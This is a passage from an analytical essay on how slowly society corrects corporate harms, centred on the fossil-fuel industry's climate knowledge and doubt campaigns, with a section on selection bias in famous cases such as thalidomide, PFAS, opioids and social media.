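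## Fossil fuels and a harm not yet corrected

Giving up CFCs cost most people very little, perhaps an extra $18 on a refrigerator. Coal, oil and gas supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and until recently nothing could replace most of them at a similar price. Burning them releases carbon dioxide (CO₂), which warms the climate. Refiners could make gasoline without lead, but they can't leave out the carbon because it makes up most of the fuel. Some power stations can capture their CO₂, at considerable expense. Otherwise, correcting the harm means replacing the fuels that most of the economy runs on.

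Stuart Russell's remark that the fossil-fuel industry "has won" suggests that companies defeated an attempt at correction. The rival explanation is that societies knew roughly what the harm was and kept burning fossil fuels because they wanted the energy. In countries where nobody campaigned hard against the science, emissions should have fallen much further if the companies were decisive, but stayed high if demand was.

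### What the industry knew

In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller told an oil-industry symposium that CO₂ from fossil fuels could warm the planet enough to melt ice and flood coastal cities. In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published a report on the danger. That same month, the head of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main American trade association, described the report to the API's members. 1965 is a better date for the warning than 1959 because the advisers' report was public and gave its reasons in detail.

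API also commissioned advice from two scientists at the Stanford Research Institute, who told it in 1968 that CO₂ deserved as much concern as smog and soot, according to Inside Climate News' *CO2’s Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry’s Radar*. They thought that temperatures were almost certain to rise and that finding ways to control CO₂ emissions was the most urgent need. Four years later, an industry-staffed council that advised the federal government praised their work on other pollutants but relied on an older, more sceptical source for CO₂. This shows that API had received a warning, but not that its members believed it.

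The evidence about Exxon is much stronger. In July 1977 James Black, one of its scientists, showed the company's top managers a graph projecting that CO₂ would make the earth hotter than at any time in the past 150,000 years. Exxon then started its own research. From 1979 it measured CO₂ in air and seawater from a supertanker, and its scientists later built climate models with academics. A 1982 briefing for managers, marked proprietary, forecast CO₂ and temperature far into the 21st century. It also said that nobody had yet found unambiguous evidence of warming, so Exxon's scientists were still predicting a harm they had not observed.

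Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked such forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained 16 forecasts of global temperature. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the forecasts and took the other four from outside research. The researchers digitized the graphs and compared each forecast with measured temperatures from the year of publication to 2019 or the forecast's last year, whichever came first.

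A temperature forecast can fail because the model is wrong, or because people burned more or less fuel than the forecaster assumed. The researchers therefore made a second comparison, which allows for the amount of CO₂. If CO₂ rises from C₀ to C₁, its extra heating effect in watts per square metre is

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C₁ ÷ C₀).

Doubling CO₂ gives about 3.7. If a model forecasts a warming of ΔT, the warming it implies for a doubling is

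3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF.

Suppose a model assumes that CO₂ will rise from 340 to 410 parts per million, which makes ΔF almost exactly 1, and forecasts 0.6 °C of warming. That forecast implies about 2.2 °C of warming for a doubling of CO₂, which researchers can compare with the real climate even if CO₂ rose by a different amount.

Measured simply as warming over time, 10 of the 16 forecasts fitted the observations, or 63%. On the second comparison, 12 did, or 75%. Some graphs showed several scenarios, and if each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 fitted the observed warming over time, or 83%. On average, the company's forecasts were about as good as those of 18 academic and government models from the same period:

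| | ExxonMobil | Academic and government |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04 °C | 0.19 ± 0.03 °C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty in the forecasts | ±21% | ±16% |

A skill score of 100% means a perfect match, and a negative score means that predicting no warming would have been more accurate. The company's earliest forecast, from 1977, was poor and predicted too much warming. Forecasts with wide error margins also pass this test more easily. The averages are more convincing than any single forecast, but two of the authors have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against the industry.

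Five of the twelve documents were published papers, and the forecasts matched what academic and government scientists were saying openly. The knowledge was therefore not secret, though people often describe these findings as proof that it was. Neither Exxon's managers nor governments can plead ignorance.

### What ExxonMobil told the public

In 1988 an internal Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the scientific body that advises governments, had already announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate, so 1995 is the best choice for the evidence date. Exxon's own scientists had predicted in the early 1980s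 that the effect would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 of the companies' documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, about 80% of the scientific papers and internal documents acknowledged that humans were warming the climate, while about 80% of the paid editorial-style advertisements in the *New York Times* expressed doubt about it. The study concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

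In *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), published in the same journal, ExxonMobil vice-president Vijay Swarup objected that Mobil, not Exxon, had run the advertisements before the merger, and that 36 advertisements were too few to support a judgement. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, the Harvard researchers answered that they had attributed every advertisement to the company that ran it, and that only 4% of Mobil's advertisements concerned climate change, so the rest were irrelevant. They also produced new evidence that Mobil knew of the danger by the early 1980s.

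Swarup's first objection has some force, because if Exxon's scientists accepted warming while Mobil's advertisements disputed it, neither company necessarily contradicted itself. But the objection doesn't apply to the years after the merger, or to Raymond, who ran Exxon before the merger and ExxonMobil after it. His public statements contradicted his own company's research.

### Campaigns against binding limits

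In 1989 oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose binding limits on emissions. Its scientific advisers did not share the doubts it publicized. In 1995 a Mobil scientist wrote in a draft primer for its members that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied and that sceptics had no convincing alternative. The coalition dropped the section about the sceptics.

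In 1998 API brought together people from Exxon, Chevron and sympathetic think tanks to draft a "Global Climate Science Communications Plan". The plan is a clear proposal to manufacture doubt. The drafters defined victory partly as ordinary citizens recognizing uncertainties in climate science, and they proposed spending several million dollars to recruit scientists, brief journalists and reach schools. The *New York Times* obtained the draft that April. Industry representatives said nobody had formally approved it, so it is better evidence of what the drafters wanted than of what they later did.

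The effect of such campaigns on policy is much harder to establish. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set binding limits for rich countries only. Three months later, State Department briefing notes for a meeting with the coalition suggested telling its members that he had done so partly because of their input, but officials may say such things to be polite. The Senate had already voted 95–0, in July 1997, against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Senators from coal and car states could easily have voted that way without doubting the science. That autumn, an allied industry group ran advertisements that attacked the treaty mainly as unfair, with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work".

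Experiments show that doubt can influence individuals. In a 2017 study by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, Americans who read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming gave higher estimates of that agreement. When they also saw a misleading petition by sceptics, nearly all of that effect disappeared. But no experiment can show how the politics of the 1990s would have gone without the coalition.

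Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode came closer to measuring a political effect in 2019, when they studied lobbying over the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Meng and Rode used share prices to estimate which companies stood to gain or lose from the bill, and compared these estimates with what the companies spent on lobbying. They concluded that lobbying had lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. That is a large effect, but the bill might well have failed without the lobbying, and lobbying openly about costs is different from misleading the public.

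### The case that society chose the product

Oil companies have an interest in saying that they merely meet demand, but the claim may still be largely true. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil’s climate change communications*, argue that ExxonMobil's emphasis on consumer "demand" shifts responsibility to its customers. Marco Simons, a lawyer for Colorado communities suing ExxonMobil, says the companies "cannot claim they were simply satisfying market demand", according to Colorado Public Radio's *Boulder’s blockbuster climate lawsuit against Suncor and Exxon Mobil has a path* (2023). The best evidence for the companies' claim comes from places where ExxonMobil's advertisements had little influence.

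State-owned companies produce more than half of the world's oil, while ExxonMobil produces about 3%. China burns more coal than all other countries combined, although its government accepts climate science and no company there campaigns against it. Norway has taxed carbon since 1991, and nearly all its new cars are electric, but its state-controlled oil company still looks for oil to sell abroad. In countries like these, the government that would have to restrict the fuel also profits from it, so it has a reason to delay even if nobody deceives it.

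Many people who support fossil fuels know how they benefit from them. According to the magazine Resources, coal, oil and gas production generally has substantial support in the places that depend on it, because it provides well-paid jobs, royalties for landowners and money for schools. Countries behave similarly when energy runs short. When war with Iran disrupted oil supplies in 2026, many countries turned to coal as a quick and cheap alternative, according to *Emisiones globales de CO2 suben en 2026 pese al descenso del petróleo* (2026), a report from the news aggregator HeadTopics. Emissions from oil fell by 1.9% that year, but those from coal rose by 0.6%.

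A government that does cut emissions pays the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five years of CO₂ emissions at the current rate, about 200 billion tonnes, adds around 0.1 °C to peak warming, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports. A country that causes 1% of these emissions could stop them completely for five years and lower peak warming by only

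0.01 × 0.1 °C = 0.001 °C.

CFCs gave governments a much easier choice, since the United States expected to gain from controlling them even if no other country did.

Some comparisons between countries don't support this explanation. The average American still causes more than twice as much CO₂ as the average person in the European Union. The EU has capped emissions from power plants and factories since 2005, and Congress has never passed such a cap. Industry campaigns were stronger in the United States and may explain part of the difference. But Europeans also live closer together, and their governments taxed gasoline heavily long before they worried about the climate.

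Even a much better American record would have made little direct difference to the temperature. The country's fossil fuels released roughly 5.5 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year from 1998 through 2025. If emissions had been 25% lower in each of those 28 years, the total saving would have been

5.5 × 0.25 × 28 ≈ 39 billion tonnes,

which at UNEP's rate is about 0.02 °C.

The indirect effect could have been far larger. Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time the world's total capacity doubled. If the United States had started buying them on a large scale in 2000, they might have become cheap in China and India years earlier. Those countries might also have accepted limits on emissions sooner if the richest country had done so first. American companies may therefore have delayed correction abroad without persuading anyone there to doubt the science, but nobody can say by how many years.

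### A partial correction

Solar power became cheap anyway. In Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026), the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, says that renewables are now the cheapest source of new electricity in most of the world and that solar has grown seven times faster than expected a decade ago. Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025) reports that by 2025, 35 countries were cutting their emissions while their economies grew, twice as many as ten years earlier.

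In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each country chooses its own target, and the agreement has no trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. Around the time it was signed, UNEP expected between 3 and 4 °C of warming by 2100, depending on the assumptions. It now expects 2.8 °C under current policies. UNEP credits the agreement with much of the drop, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Cheap solar power would have lowered the projection even without a treaty, though government targets and subsidies helped make solar cheap.

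UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1 °C in 2024 to 2.8 °C in 2025, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes part of the fall to changes in method. The figure did not improve in 2026, and the projection that assumes countries keep their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5 °C to 2.6 °C. According to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, it rose because UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions upwards and the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

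A country that leaves the agreement may still have legal duties. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised unanimously that customary international law also requires governments to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. According to the court, a government that fails to do so, for instance by licensing or subsidizing fossil fuels, may be acting unlawfully and may owe compensation. The opinion could strengthen claims in other courts, but it is advisory, and the judges cannot make anyone cut emissions.

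Global greenhouse gas emissions have not begun a lasting fall. UNEP estimates that they were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2025, about the same as in 2024. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, expects CO₂ from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% to 38.2 billion tonnes. But it expects total CO₂ to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes because of fires and damage to forests, as dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports. The Iran war probably caused much of the fall in fossil emissions. Diário de Notícias' *Emissões de combustíveis fósseis deverão cair em 2026* (2026) reports expected falls of 1.5% in the EU, 1.3% in the United States and 0.9% in China, and an expected rise of 4.4% in India.

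Warming would continue even if emissions levelled off. If factories emit a constant amount of a CFC, the amount in the air eventually stops rising. But a large part of each tonne of CO₂ stays in the air for centuries or longer, so the temperature keeps rising until people remove about as much CO₂ as they add. To return to 1.5 °C by 2100 after exceeding it, the world would need to emit 45% less in 2035 than in 2025. The pledges would cut emissions by 11–15%. The world would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air. The geographer Julia Pongratz told dpa-AFX that new removal technologies remove as much CO₂ in a year as fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

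Counting from the 1965 warning and the 1995 evidence, the lags are:

| Place | First rule to cut the harm materially | Rule date | Warning date to rule date | Evidence date to rule date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Cap on power plants and factories | 2005 | 40 years | 10 years |
| United States | Greenhouse gas limits for new cars | 2012 | 47 years | 17 years |
| World | None yet | – | 61 years so far | 31 years so far |

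The word "materially" overstates the European cap's effect. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the cap had reduced the EU's total emissions by 3.8% between 2008 and 2016. The American rule no longer exists.

### The American reversal

The American car limits depended partly on the legal victory over leaded gasoline. Congress then amended the Clean Air Act to let the EPA regulate pollution it could reasonably expect to endanger people. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act, and in 2009 the EPA formally found that they endanger public health and welfare.

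On February 12, 2026, the agency repealed this "endangerment finding" and all federal greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks. Its main argument, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, was that the act does not authorize vehicle standards to address global climate change. WHQR's *Environmental groups sue EPA over climate regulation rollbacks* (2026) reports that Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, also said the 2009 finding had relied on "the most pessimistic views" of the science. If the courts accept the legal argument, which does not depend on that claim, a government can abandon the limits without disputing that emissions are harmful.

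Seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week, and 24 states followed in March. By mid-August the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the lead rule in 1976, had still not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation. The blog accuses the court of stalling. A later administration could normally restore a repealed rule. But a ruling for the EPA might permanently prevent future administrations from limiting greenhouse gases from transport, according to a Harvard briefing cited in ECNS's *U.S. states contest Environmental Protection Agency's rollback of greenhouse gas endangerment finding* (2026).

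Cities and states have also tried to make oil companies pay for damage, as states once did with tobacco companies. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. They say the companies hid the danger of fossil fuels, which increased demand and left taxpayers to pay for fires and floods. The companies deny wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid* (2026). Woodruff's *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?* (2026) counts more than 30 similar suits, while Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid to 'Escape Trial'* (2026) counts nearly 60.

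After eight years, no jury has heard Boulder's evidence. The Supreme Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026, about whether federal law blocks the suit. Justice Elena Kagan asked why the suit differed from the tobacco cases. The companies' lawyer answered that smokers had suffered more directly and that the tobacco claims involved a more traditional kind of misrepresentation. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the justices could split 4–4, which would let the suit go ahead. Aspen Public Radio expects no decision before spring 2027 (*SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder*, 2026).

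In this case the companies argue that the Clean Air Act leaves greenhouse gases to the federal government. The Trump administration supports them, but argues elsewhere that the act gives the EPA no power to limit those gases from vehicles. If both arguments succeed, neither the agency nor a state jury could make anyone pay for the climate harm from car exhaust, and only Congress could change that.

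A trial would probably be the best test so far of whether companies or customers were responsible. Boulder would have to show that the companies misled people and that people burned more fuel as a result. A large award would work rather like a pollution tax, since damages would, according to Boulder's lawyer, make the companies "internalize a portion of the costs" of their activities (Aspen Public Radio, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*, 2026).

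### How far the industry has won

"It has won" fairly describes American national politics. Congress has never capped emissions or taxed carbon, the EPA has repealed its limits on emissions from cars, and no oil company has paid damages for climate change after a trial. The companies' campaigns probably contributed to this, though voters' dislike of expensive fuel did too, perhaps as much.

The phrase is much less fair as an account of the whole world. American oil companies did not trick the Chinese government into building coal power stations, and most of the growth in emissions since 1990 has been in Asia. The industry is also not a single optimizer. American coal use has fallen by more than half since 2007, mainly because gas companies undercut coal companies, and several large coal producers went bankrupt. Oil companies may also lose many of their customers to electric cars, regardless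 of what they tell the public.

An oil company whose field will be empty in thirty years needs to delay strict limits only until then. Cheap batteries may later end demand for oil, but by then the company will have sold its oil, and much of the CO₂ from burning it will remain in the air for centuries.

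## Whether the famous cases are a fair sample

People who argue about AI remember fossil fuels and the other four industries because each did enormous damage, usually for a long time after somebody had warned about it, so the five aren't a random sample. A list chosen for long delays will contain long delays, however quickly society usually reacts. We can learn from the five histories that correction can take decades, and a good deal about what slows it down, but not how often it takes that long.

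### The missing cases

Harms that society stops early rarely become famous. If an inspector rejects a poisonous paint before it reaches the shops, nobody writes a history of it. Leaving out such cases makes society look worse at correcting harms than it is. Harms that nobody has recognized are missing too, and leaving them out makes society look better, since they take the longest to correct. A historian listing harmful industries in 1945 would probably have left out cigarettes.

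Invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose 120 products do serious harm. Society corrects 80 of them 5 years after they go on sale, and 20 of them after 40 years. Nobody has noticed the harm from the other 20, which have been on sale for 60 years. If one quick correction and five slow ones become famous, the famous cases took an average of

(1 × 5 + 5 × 40) ÷ 6 ≈ 34 years

to correct. The average for all 100 corrected products is 12 years. Adding the 20 unnoticed products raises it to at least 20 years, because their clock is still running. A person who knew only the six famous cases could not work out either figure.

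Nobody can look back on a history in which control failed fatally, because nobody would survive it. If one civilization had a 10% chance of destroying itself over two centuries and another had a 90% chance, any historians alive at the end of either period would find that their civilization had survived. They could therefore learn little from survival alone about which kind they lived in, although philosophers disagree about whether it is weak evidence for the safer kind. The five-step reassuring argument uses survival as a premise. Katja Grace's argument relies on it less directly, since people may see companies as no threat to the world partly because no company has destroyed it yet.

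If profitable products had often come close to ending civilization, survivors would have recorded many near misses, but there are few on record. CFCs may be one, if Paul Crutzen was right that similar products made with bromine could have ruined the ozone layer before anyone knew to look. The shortage of near misses is somewhat reassuring about companies, but only for dangers that tend to produce near misses before a catastrophe.

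### The "Late Lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has twice tried to learn from a larger set of cases. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the editors chose fourteen well-known hazards, including asbestos, CFCs, benzene and the fuel additive MTBE. Scientists understood these hazards well enough for the editors to judge how governments had handled them. The editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what people could learn from it. The agency concluded that governments clearly ignored many early warnings and even some "loud and late" ones, but that nobody could have foreseen some of the damage.

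The editors openly stated that all fourteen cases were "false negatives", hazards that governments had wrongly treated as harmless. Many authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. Such people know the material better than almost anyone, but they are unlikely to conclude that the alarm was premature.

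The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added leaded gasoline, secondhand smoke, the pesticide DDT and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, among other cases. Members of the Collegium Ramazzini advised the agency on the choice of topics. Irving Selikoff, the doctor who studied asbestos insulation workers, had helped found that academy. According to the historical chapters, there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and the companies responsible were slow or obstructive. These findings agree with the histories of lead and tobacco, but partly because the report covers the same histories, so they aren't independent confirmation.

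Both reports favour the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should weigh the costs and act against serious possible harms before the proof is strong. According to Cambridge Network, critics see the principle as a blunt instrument that kills new technologies. They can also object that the agency chose cases in which precaution would have helped, so the cases were bound to support it. This objection is largely right about what the reports can prove. The reports can still teach a great deal about how such harms happen, though they can't show how common those harms are.

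The 2001 editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, and several pointed to *Facts versus Fears*, an American publication with about 25 of them. When the editors offered to print the strongest half dozen, the people who had recommended the publication looked at it more closely and declined.

### How many false alarms were false

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) studied the problem more thoroughly in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. By searching the literature and interviewing experts, they found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They compared each one with reviews by international scientific bodies or, where none existed, with national reviews and journal articles.

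A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk, and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence", or 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 report, list all 88, which divide as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
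| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Some of the accusations of false alarm look very weak now, including those about ozone depletion, global warming, asbestos in schools, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. The critics who made them had a strong incentive to find good examples, so the fact that they found so few is some evidence that false alarms were rare.

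Still, the number four depends heavily on the definition. The false scare over the MMR vaccine led British parents to leave children unvaccinated, but it doesn't count because no regulator acted on it. Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, doesn't count either, because its maker withdrew it in 1983 in response to lawsuits over birth defects. Later studies found no sign that it caused them, and a drug with the same ingredients returned to the American market in 2013. In the 32 disputed cases, Hansen and his colleagues in effect required proof of harmlessness, reversing Robert Kehoe's demand for proof of harm. If all 32 turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

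Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also challenges the 28 "real" risks. He complains that the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and treated claimed statistical associations as known causes. He argues that even a nonexistent risk can count as real by such criteria. Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting involves some subjective judgement, but think other researchers would find few false alarms too.

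Even if Hansen and Tickner are right, their count doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautionary rules are mistaken, because the 88 are a list of complaints, not a sample of rules. They suggest that false alarms may be rare partly because agencies work so hard to avoid them. If governments acted on weaker evidence, a larger share of their rules would presumably be mistaken.

### Early action and over-reaction

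Thalidomide is a famous case of a harm that the United States largely avoided. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By law, the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey found the safety data thin and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British journal about nerve damage in patients and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

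In November 1961 the German doctor Widukind Lenz warned publicly that thalidomide was causing severe birth defects, and its German maker withdrew it within two weeks. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company seeking approval had given samples to over a thousand doctors. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, did not foresee the birth defects, but the company had to satisfy her before it could sell the drug, whereas the makers of leaded gasoline could sell it until somebody proved it harmful. If every regulator had acted as Kelsey did, hardly anyone would remember the thalidomide case. Despite the case's fame, "Late Lessons" (2001) left it out.

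In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread drug resistance or cancer. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. American guidelines followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them over the next few years as no harm appeared.

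It is hard to say what this proves, because the record would look the same whether the precautions prevented an accident or there was never much danger. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it. The biotechnology industry also barely existed, so the pause put very little profit at risk and is a poor guide to how companies would respond to a similar request.

The swine flu programme of 1976 is a clearer case of over-reaction. In January a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a planned cost of $135 million. Officials stopped the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The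 disease had affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost about $225 million.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was probably reasonable at the time. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, so a $135 million programme that could prevent a similar loss would pay for itself if the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 3.5%. No vaccine would have prevented the whole loss, but officials thought the chance was well above 3.5%. Their mistake was to reject a cheaper precaution. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus returned, but his committee never properly discussed the idea.

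The threat in that case was a virus, so saccharin, a commercial product, is a closer parallel to the corporate histories. In 1977 Congress required a warning label on foods containing the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists eventually concluded that the mechanism doesn't operate in humans, and Congress removed the requirement in 2000. Hansen and Tickner write that governments can quickly catch over-regulation, but this correction took 23 years. But saccharin stayed on sale, and the label did much less damage than another 23 years of leaded gasoline would have.

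### Whether lags are shrinking

Even if society was slow to correct the harms in the famous cases, it may have become quicker since. Three more recent American cases allow a rough check: PFAS (durable chemicals that make pans non-stick and fabrics waterproof), prescription opioids, and social media that may be addictive to children. Their dates are less certain than those of the older cases.

| Case | Warning date | Evidence date | Rule date | Warning date to rule date |
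|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1925 | Late 1970s | 1974 | 49 years |
| PFAS | 2000 | 2012 | None fully in force | 26 years so far |
| Opioids | 2001 | 2011 | 2014 | 13 years |
| Social media | 2017 | Not reached | 2026, for Meta only | 9 years |

For PFAS, the warning date is when the EPA said publicly that one of these chemicals, PFOS, built up in people and might endanger them. The evidence date is when a panel of epidemiologists finished linking another, PFOA, to six diseases in a study of about 69,000 people. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) describes the first national drinking-water limits, which cover six of some 15,000 PFAS. Water companies got years to comply, and in May 2025 the EPA said it would extend the deadline for two of the chemicals and withdraw the limits on the other four. But the table makes the correction look slower than it was.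 The main American producer of PFOS announced in 2000 that it would stop making it, and the amount in Americans' blood then fell by more than 85% in under twenty years without a national limit.

The table also understates the delay. DuPont, which had made CFCs, began using PFOA in Teflon around 1951 and found it in tap water near its West Virginia factory in 1984. It did not tell the public, so the count starts only in 2000. Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged false alarms puts Teflon under "the jury is still out".

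The opioid dates start with the FDA's stronger warning on OxyContin in 2001, five years after the drug's launch. The Centers for Disease Control called painkiller overdoses an epidemic in 2011, and in 2014 the government tightened control of hydrocodone, then the most widely prescribed opioid. Prescriptions for it fell by about a fifth in a year. But many addicted people turned to heroin and illegal fentanyl, and yearly deaths from all opioids rose from about 29,000 in 2014 to about 82,000 in 2022 before falling. Dating the correction from 2001 is generous, because doctors had known since the nineteenth century that opioids were addictive, and American law had restricted them since 1914. Manufacturers had partly undone that earlier correction.

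Courts have acted on social media before the science is settled. The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in 2017 that smartphones and social media were making teenagers depressed. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies found that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing services that harmed a young woman, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jurors awarded her $6 million and found that the companies had failed to warn users of a danger they knew or should have known about, according to The Straits Times' *US jury finds Meta, YouTube liable in social media addiction trial*. The companies blamed other causes, including her home life, and both have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict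 over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Other cases against Meta involved larger sums. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million a day earlier for failing to protect young users from predators. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) reports that Meta settled with state attorneys general for $17.1 billion on August 26. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) gives a total of up to $18 billion for settlements with nearly every state and territory, and says that Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. The second Los Angeles case produced no verdict because Snap, the last defendant, also settled before trial, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction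 lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026).

The August agreement is the best candidate for a rule date, but it binds only one company, and nobody yet knows whether the changes will help. A jury's finding about one woman also can't establish what social media does to teenagers in general. This will be one of the faster corrections if the harm proves real and widespread, and a false alarm if it doesn't.

Lags appear to shrink from the top of the table to the bottom, but the table can't establish that they are shrinking, because recent cases would look quick even if nothing had improved. A harm with a warning date of 2001 and a lag of 49 years will not reach its rule date until 2050, so it can't yet appear among completed corrections. Lags may still be shrinking, plausibly because governments created environmental agencies around 1970 and lawyers can now obtain internal documents, but the older record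 doesn't show a steady trend. Thalidomide left the German market within two weeks of Lenz's warning in 1961, and the United States restricted CFC sprays four years after the warning about CFCs.

### A list drawn up in advance

Collections of famous corporate harms include only cases where harm occurred, much like a smoking study that interviews only cancer patients. A fair test would start with warnings and track which ones proved right, as Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill recorded the smoking habits of healthy doctors and then tracked who developed lung cancer.

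Since 1977, American law has required companies to notify the EPA when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. The thousands of notices they have sent are one possible starting point for a fairer sample. A researcher could draw 200 notices from the early 1980s at random. One group of experts would judge how serious each warning looked at the time, without knowing what happened next. Another would judge from present evidence whether the harm was real. The researcher would look up the regulations and sales figures for each chemical only after both groups had finished.

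The researcher would have to keep the unfinished cases in the count. Suppose ten of the warnings were right, and governments acted on five of them after 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 years, while the other five harms continue after 40. The average lag for the completed corrections is 15 years, but that average leaves out the half of the harms that remain uncorrected. The same sample would show how many warnings were wrong, how often governments acted on those, and how much damage those mistakes did.

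The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this method in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He took health warnings that appeared in the American news between 1948 and 1971 and checked which ones later science had confirmed. News coverage is also selective, but the journalists chose which warnings to cover without knowing which would be confirmed.

A random sample would mainly show how society handles weak opponents, because most chemicals earn their makers too little to be worth forty years of lobbying. But people who compare companies with AI care about products as profitable as cigarettes or gasoline. A researcher could instead include every warning about an industry above a certain size, but few industries have been that large, and the five famous cases would make up much of the list.

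## Whether the lessons carry over to AI

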